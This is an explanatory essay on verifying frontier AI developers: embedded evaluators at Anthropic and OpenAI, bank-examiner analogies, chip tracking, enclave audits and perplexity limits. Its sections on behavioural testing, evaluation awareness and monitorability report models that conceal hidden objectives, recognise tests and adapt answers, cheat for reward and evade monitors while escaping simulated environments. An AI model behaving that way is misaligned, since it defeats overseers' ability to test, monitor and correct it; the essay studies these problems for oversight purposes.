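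Apollo's main protection is its right to describe these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal weakens its conclusions. Readers then know that something is missing, which is better than a report that hides the gap, but they don't know what it is.

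Apollo will also test four specific claims instead of giving a general opinion on safety. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. A single counterexample would show that at least one claim is false, which makes the result harder to obscure than a verdict that the company's safety is "good overall".

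Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the pilots but thought they fell short of what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's November announcement instead presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, which requires only an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots plausibly meet that requirement, and hopes they will lead to the fuller access Altman promised. He also says Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The project may make the models safer, but it is not much of a check on OpenAI if Goodfire reports mainly to the company.

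OpenAI has a partial defence, because nobody has settled what an embedded evaluator should be able to see. Brundage and colleagues described standards for such work as nascent. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions, which Transluce will use to describe the terms it worked under, but no law requires a company to meet them. Starting with a few short projects is also reasonable, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a broader one in early 2027. But the lack of an industry standard does not explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier.

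### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has already published results from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. If so, each model could help build the next one before outsiders had assessed the risks. The work took about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That adds up to roughly half a year's work for one person. Much of the work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so the study may understate what METR can now do.

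Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applied to tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. The team said it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 times or three times the old one.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for METR's choices about the analysis. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied those choices, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

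METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement very uncertain. It was confident that the acceleration did not come simply from Anthropic expanding its computing power for training at a faster rate than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) also describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the training run, and the idea may turn out to be wrong.

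The most useful result for judging embedded evaluation concerned Anthropic's own reporting. Brinsa recounts that in August Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. METR read the private version of the report, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

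Anthropic's public statement of "less than two" was a fair reading of the company's best guess, since the private report said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the statement left out how close the figure was to the line and how unsure the company was, and nobody outside could have known this without the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

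Readers have to trust METR on much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

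Anthropic's reason is serious. A detailed account of how one company doubled its pace might help others do the same and speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. But the same reason would justify withholding nearly everything METR needs to show to support its conclusions on this subject. One solution would be to let a second evaluator or a government body read the full version and say publicly whether the evidence supports what METR wrote, much as colleges in Gujarat repeated a sample of the auditors' readings.

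METR also worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with its staff, and did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models. It saw far more non-public information than auditors typically see in a Level 1 audit on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, and it looked beyond any single model. METR could not have ruled out deception by Anthropic and did not claim to.

### Can METR be independent?

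Gyges (2026), the sharpest critic of Amodei's plan, flatly denies that METR is a meaningful check on Anthropic in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before Anthropic published its terms.

The main objection is that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would generally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also notes that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR grew, and that Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR accepts no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models,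 which Gyges values at millions of dollars.

METR funds itself through donations, and its policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. Disclosure helps readers but does not make an evaluator less sympathetic to friends. METR's public criticism of Anthropic is better evidence in its favour. In May 2026, reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so the criticism evidently did not lead the company to shut METR out.

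These disagreements were about how to interpret evidence, and none of them stopped a product. Nobody yet knows how METR would behave, or how Anthropic would respond, if a finding threatened a launch worth billions of dollars. Social ties are also hard to avoid in a young field where few people can do this work. Anthropic says evaluators must have expertise in evaluating frontier models and hold no shares in the company. A strict rule against personal ties would exclude many of the people with that expertise.

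Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, most of whom do not evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so METR can now afford to hire more people. Small teams have also found important problems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. That October, two people from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. But confirming that a company had kept a promise to slow down would require watching everything it does, which takes far more people than looking for a weakness.

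Gyges considers revocable access the least important objection, but it may be the hardest to answer. METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them, so even honest evaluators might choose a less awkward question or accept a redaction they could have fought. Ending the arrangement would do Anthropic some harm, because people would ask what METR had found. The harm would be smaller if Anthropic let the agreement quietly expire or declined the requests that mattered most.

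### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's comparison to bank examiners sets a high standard, because METR has none of their legal powers or protections. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, sometimes for years at a time. Federal law gives examiners access to a bank's records, and the bank cannot send them away. Anyone who deliberately deceives them can go to prison. If they find unsafe practices, their agencies can order the bank to stop, fine it, or remove its executives.

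METR has the right to tell the public about problems it finds at Anthropic. Bank examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential by law, so the public seldom learns what they found. But examiners can force a bank to change, and METR cannot make Anthropic fix a problem. METR's influence depends on whether customers, investors, staff or politicians care enough about what it publishes.

The banks also show that an evaluator can take industry money without depending on any one company's favour. Banks fund the Comptroller's office through compulsory fees and cannot withhold them after a bad report. The system worked less well when a lender could change regulators. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched to a federal agency with a reputation for being lenient. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency. AI companies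 have even more freedom, because they choose their evaluators and can choose to have none.

Strong legal powers have not made bank examination reliable. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from London, although the Comptroller's office had around 65 examiners working at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld some information and that examiners had not followed up reports that the traders were exceeding their risk limits. At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The Comptroller's office later admitted that its examiners had known in 2010 of 700 internal complaints about staff gaming the sales system. The practice continued for years, and a newspaper first showed the public how bad it was.

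Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 because of problems its supervisors had partly seen. The Federal Reserve's own review counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings at the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. The supervisors were slow to see how serious the problems were, and then slow to insist that the bank fix them.

These failures are easier to count than successes, since nobody reports on a bank that stayed solvent because an examiner intervened. A chance drop in supervision gives a fairer test. In 1983 the agency that supervised US savings and loan associations moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the supervisory staff did not go with it. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that associations in that region then took bigger risks than similar ones elsewhere. Examiners had evidently been restraining them, though imperfectly.

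The number of examiners may matter less than Gyges suggests. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, and the Comptroller's office had one resident examiner there for every 4,000 of them. By that measure, six evaluators is a lot for a company with a few thousand staff. But bank examiners have standard accounts, legal limits on risk and a century of past failures to learn from, while METR has to work out what to measure as it goes along. Its own staff disagreed about what the evidence at Anthropic meant.

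Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Anthropic has gone furthest in giving evaluators access, and donors have supplied more resources. Neither company has promised to delay a model because an evaluator objects. A law could give evaluators a right of entry that companies cannot revoke, make it a crime to deceive them, and name an authority that must respond to their findings within a fixed time. That authority would also have to be willing to act while the company was still making money, as the cases of Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank show.

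## What can be verified about AI models and computing power?

American inspectors under the INF Treaty could stop a railway car and measure the missile inside. An AI model is a file of numbers that fits on a few hard drives, and an inspector who counts the copies in one building learns nothing about copies elsewhere. Most people who want verifiable rules on frontier AI have therefore settled on tracking chips, which are physical and which developers cannot do without.

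### Counting chips

The United States briefly had a rule based on computing power, or compute. A 2023 order by President Biden required companies to tell the government about plans to train any model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The order did not require any particular test, and the government reversed it in January 2025.

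A run of that size is hard to do quietly. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip when the order came out, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. The job would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 7,900 years on one chip. A group with 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years. To finish in about three months, a developer would need some 30,000 chips, which would have cost around $900 million and drawn 21 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips are several times faster, but developers have also moved on to larger runs.

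Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest circuits. An inspectorate could therefore start its records of these chips at a handful of factories.

In 2023, Mauricio Baker compared nuclear verification with AI verification. According to Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Baker thought verifying AI might become no harder than the verification already achieved in arms control, provided that inspectors focus on hardware and someone develops the methods in advance.

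### Catching a secret training run

Knowing where the chips are does not show what they are doing. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, tackled this problem in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model. In outline, his scheme works like this:

1. **Register the chips.** An authority records who owns each high-end chip from the factory onwards, and inspectors check that the chips are where the records put them.
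2. **Save snapshots.** Built-in software on each chip occasionally stores evidence of the model weights in its memory. This can be a "hash", a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights change. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights.
3. **Keep a transcript.** For every large run, the developer keeps the code, the data, the settings and copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints.
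4. **Sample the chips.** Inspectors pick chips at random, read the stored fingerprints, and ask the developer which transcript explains each one.
5. **Repeat pieces of the training.** Starting from one checkpoint, inspectors re-run the next stretch on the stated data and see whether they reach the next checkpoint. They do this on computers that both sides trust, so the model need not leave the developer's control.
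6. **Apply the rule.** Once inspectors believe the transcript, they can check how large the run was and whether it broke any agreed limit.

Inspectors would not need to examine many chips to catch a large violation. If a secret run uses a share s of the chips and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one that took part is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a developer secretly uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. If the developer has a million chips and secretly uses 1,000, inspectors need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance.

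The same arithmetic applies to the transcript. If 5% of its segments are false, inspectors who repeat 60 random segments have about a 95% chance of finding one. That means redoing 6% of the training if the transcript has 1,000 segments and 0.6% if it has 10,000, but the developer has to store ten times as many checkpoints in the second case. Sampling works badly against small violations. If a developer slipped forbidden data into one segment out of 10,000, it would probably go undetected, so negotiators would have to decide how small a violation they could tolerate missing, as they did with nuclear tests.

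### Which parts exist

Shavit's scheme depends on equipment that nobody has fully built. Later designs spread the risk over several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the 2025 study that described a "Prover" and a "Verifier", proposes six largely independent layers. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A government that defeated the chips' security features would still have to evade the monitoring devices and keep its engineers quiet.

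| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Manufacturers' sales records and export licences | A complete list of existing chips and their owners |
| Logs on chips | Features that let some chips prove which software they are running | Logs that an owner with a soldering iron cannot forge or switch off |
| Re-running samples | Checkpoints, which developers already save | A reliable way to tell cheating from rounding errors |
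| Data-centre inspections | Satellite images and electricity records that reveal large sites | A right to enter, and a way to find chips spread over many small sites |
| Interviews | Whistleblower laws in some places | Protection for staff whose own government is breaking the rules |

Rounding makes it harder to verify a computation by re-running it. Chips add long lists of numbers in varying orders and round as they go, so even an honest re-run can give a slightly different result. Inspectors therefore have to allow some margin, and a skilled cheater may be able to hide a forbidden change within it.

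Chip records already have large gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Chips sold before a register began would be just as hard to trace.

Inspectors can also interview the people involved. A run on thousands of chips needs engineers, technicians and someone to pay for the electricity, and inspectors can question them separately and compare their answers with the logs. The best lead may come from a person, as it did with Biopreparat.

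Hastings-Woodhouse wants any government-run effort to build AGI to include a dedicated project to develop verification technology. The case for starting this work early also applies to private developers, because new security features take years to design and older chips remain in use long after new ones go on sale. Monitoring for nuclear tests also took years to catch up with what negotiators wanted.

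Even with perfect monitoring, a limit on compute would become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would permit a model that would originally have needed eight times as much compute. Reinforcement learning is also hard to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which puts much the same load on the chips.

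### Testing a sealed model

Compute records can show how large a training run was, but not what the finished model can do. Someone has to test the model to find that out. The company does not trust an outsider with its model, and the outsider does not trust the company with secret test questions, because the company could train the model to answer them.

An attestable audit lets an auditor test a company's model without seeing the model or showing the company the test questions. The test runs in a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a sealed part of a computer whose memory is designed to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. The company loads its model in encrypted form and the auditor loads the questions. The enclave takes a fingerprint of the model, the questions and the testing program, runs the test, and releases only the score and a certificate signed with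 a key built into the chip. Anyone can check the signature. A customer who later uses the model through similar hardware can also confirm that its fingerprint matches the certificate, so the company cannot pass the test with one model and sell another.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype for *Attestable Audits* (2025) and ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had published. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), Seth and Sankarapu judge that enclaves can already handle some checks on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They think the overhead is still prohibitive for frontier models with 405 billion or more.

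In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from secure enclaves on Intel and AMD processors. An AI company usually has physical access to its own servers, so auditors would also need cameras, tamper-evident seals or a machine at a neutral site. The certificate is also only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip, which is a problem for rival governments. China, for example, has little reason to trust a certificate from an American chip.

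If the enclave works, an outsider can be sure that a specific model got the reported score on a specific test. That would settle many disputes about whether a company kept its promise, but a score on a poor test would still reveal little about the model.

### What tests of behaviour cannot show

Some claims about a model are easy to test. If evaluators get a model to write a working cyberattack, they have shown that it can. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence for claims like this one and for limits on bias, but they object to using the same tests to show that a model has no hidden objective or would never deceive its overseers.

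A model with no hidden objective and a model that conceals one whenever it might be under test would give evaluators the same answers. In the terms used earlier for inspectors, the chance of detection is zero, so a clean report doesn't change the odds that a model has a hidden objective.

Laws increasingly ask for this sort of assurance anyway. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks and compared the evidence each implicitly calls for with the access outside evaluators normally get. They found at least one mismatch in each of the seven they studied most closely. They put California's SB 53 in the worst category because it asks developers to assess catastrophic risks but doesn't give outsiders the access to check those assessments. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a third-party safety determination.

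Engineers also rely on tests to certify aircraft, and aircraft are very safe. But Seth and Sankarapu argue that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions a plane will meet. Nobody can draw similar limits around a general-purpose AI agent.

They also want evaluators to examine the model's internal activity. One method is the linear probe, a simple formula that uses this activity to estimate whether, for example, an answer is deceptive. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. A probe's usefulness also depends on how common deception is. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe like this would flag about 97 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones in every 100,000. Only about one flagged answer in eleven would be deceptive, and a person would have to work out which.

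A developer could also train a model, deliberately or not, to keep the probe quiet without becoming more honest. Seth and Sankarapu concede this, and propose that a verifier combine three kinds of evidence:

- a probe for the property in question;
- an experiment that alters parts of the model to see which ones produce the behaviour;
- a comparison of the model before and after its safety training.

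The verifier would set the passing scores beforehand, repeat each analysis inside an enclave, and publish every result, including failures. They propose this only as a voluntary trial because they do not think research on models' inner workings is mature enough to close the gap alone.

Their argument is strongest for a model that never makes a mistake in hiding its misbehaviour. Ordinary testing has exposed deception and cheating by current models many times, so behavioural tests are still worth running. However, they become less useful as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

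### Models that notice the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can recognize that it may be undergoing a test without being explicitly programmed to, an ability called evaluation awareness. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Small mistakes in a simulated environment, such as a tool that returns implausible data, can reveal that it is a test.

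The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same in a model from Anthropic. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave just as well when it suspects nothing, but evaluators who see good behaviour in such a test can no longer be confident that they would see it elsewhere.

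One response is to monitor models during real work, where there is no test to detect. Companies commonly use a second AI model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's tests support Pachocki's report that this is getting harder, because models write down less of their reasoning and can better control what they write. Recent models told to escape from weak simulated test environments also evaded a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. AISI does not think any other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

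The institute had predicted much of this in May, after interviewing 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues). The December technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

This also affects any verification scheme based on logs. An inspector can confirm that a company kept its promise to run a monitor on every agent for a year, but the monitor may have become much less effective by the end. Inspectors would have to keep testing the monitor with planted faults, as they might test evaluation teams.

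### A speed limit measured in perplexity

Amodei called for companies to slow down but left open what they should measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although they would help its competitors. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

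Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. To score it, testers look up the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and calculate

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Log-perplexity is also called the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. For both measures, a lower value means the model predicted the text better. Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and 1. The log-perplexity is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, so on average the model was as uncertain as it would be between two equally likely options.

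OpenAI measures its models' log-perplexity on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

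Perplexity has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit. If a developer finds a way to train a better model with the same compute, the model's perplexity falls. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Unlike a limit on perplexity, a limit on compute would gradually allow better models as training methods improved.

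Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, show how much this leaves out:

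| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 could do far more.

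Kaplan's other objections are that companies could shift the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test, and that a limit might lead them to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, which it does not cover and which could be more dangerous. That danger is plausible because a model rewarded for success may learn to cheat.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a file, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.125. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but each company also measures on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. A common test text would have to stay secret, or companies could train on it. An attestable audit might solve this problem, since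 neither the model nor the text would have to leave the enclave.

An average can also hide a dangerous speciality. A model could become much better at predicting virology papers while its overall perplexity hardly changed. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) noted that researchers usually report perplexity on one large mixture of text, and they built a test, *Paloma*, that measures it separately for 546 kinds of English and computer code.

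Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt limits based on loss "and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This condition is the hardest part of the plan to verify. An auditor could confirm a loss of 0.70, but nobody has a comparable figure for how well a company understands its model, and AISI's findings suggest that monitoring is getting worse.

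Kaplan would track several measures together, including overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that embedded evaluators also monitor how the company divides its compute among different uses. Compute allocation is probably the easiest of these to verify, because it leaves records on machines that an outsider can inspect. How much AI speeds up research is closer to what people fear, but METR's work at Anthropic showed that estimating it takes a lot of judgement.

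Using several measures makes it harder for a company to improve its numbers without slowing down, but it also gives the company more to argue about when the measures give different results. American and Soviet seismologists each preferred the formula that suited their own government. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can yet tell whether each company prefers the measure that would restrict it less.

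### Washington and Beijing

Verification between companies needs only their consent or a national law, but a limit on China and the United States would need something like a treaty. Hatz's review explains where the comparison between such a treaty and nuclear agreements fails. Like enriched uranium, chips are scarce and essential, but they are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. If someone publishes or steals a trained model's weights, others can also use the model without repeating the training, and uranium has no equivalent.

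Hatz finds that the comparison still gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic problems, warnings about what is likely to fail, and evidence that governments have seriously considered radical plans. One work she reviews draws on the INF Treaty to argue that permitted AI systems must be easy to tell apart from forbidden ones. This distinction is harder to draw with chips than with missiles, because the same data centre can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

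The political problems are at least as hard as the engineering problems. In 1946 the American Baruch Plan proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to another work Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. A scheme that relied on American-designed chips and certificates signed with American keys would invite the same objection from China. Devices that the two countries designed together and could both take apart would be easier to accept.

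Talks between the two governments have not reached this stage. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America.

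None of these announcements described a way to check compliance, and human control would be hard to verify first. An officer who spends two seconds approving each target a computer suggests is still involved in the decision, and a foreign inspector could not easily show that the officer exercised no real judgement. Large data centres are much easier to verify, because both governments can already see many of them from space. But Washington and Beijing have not announced any exchange of site lists like the one that began verification under the INF Treaty.
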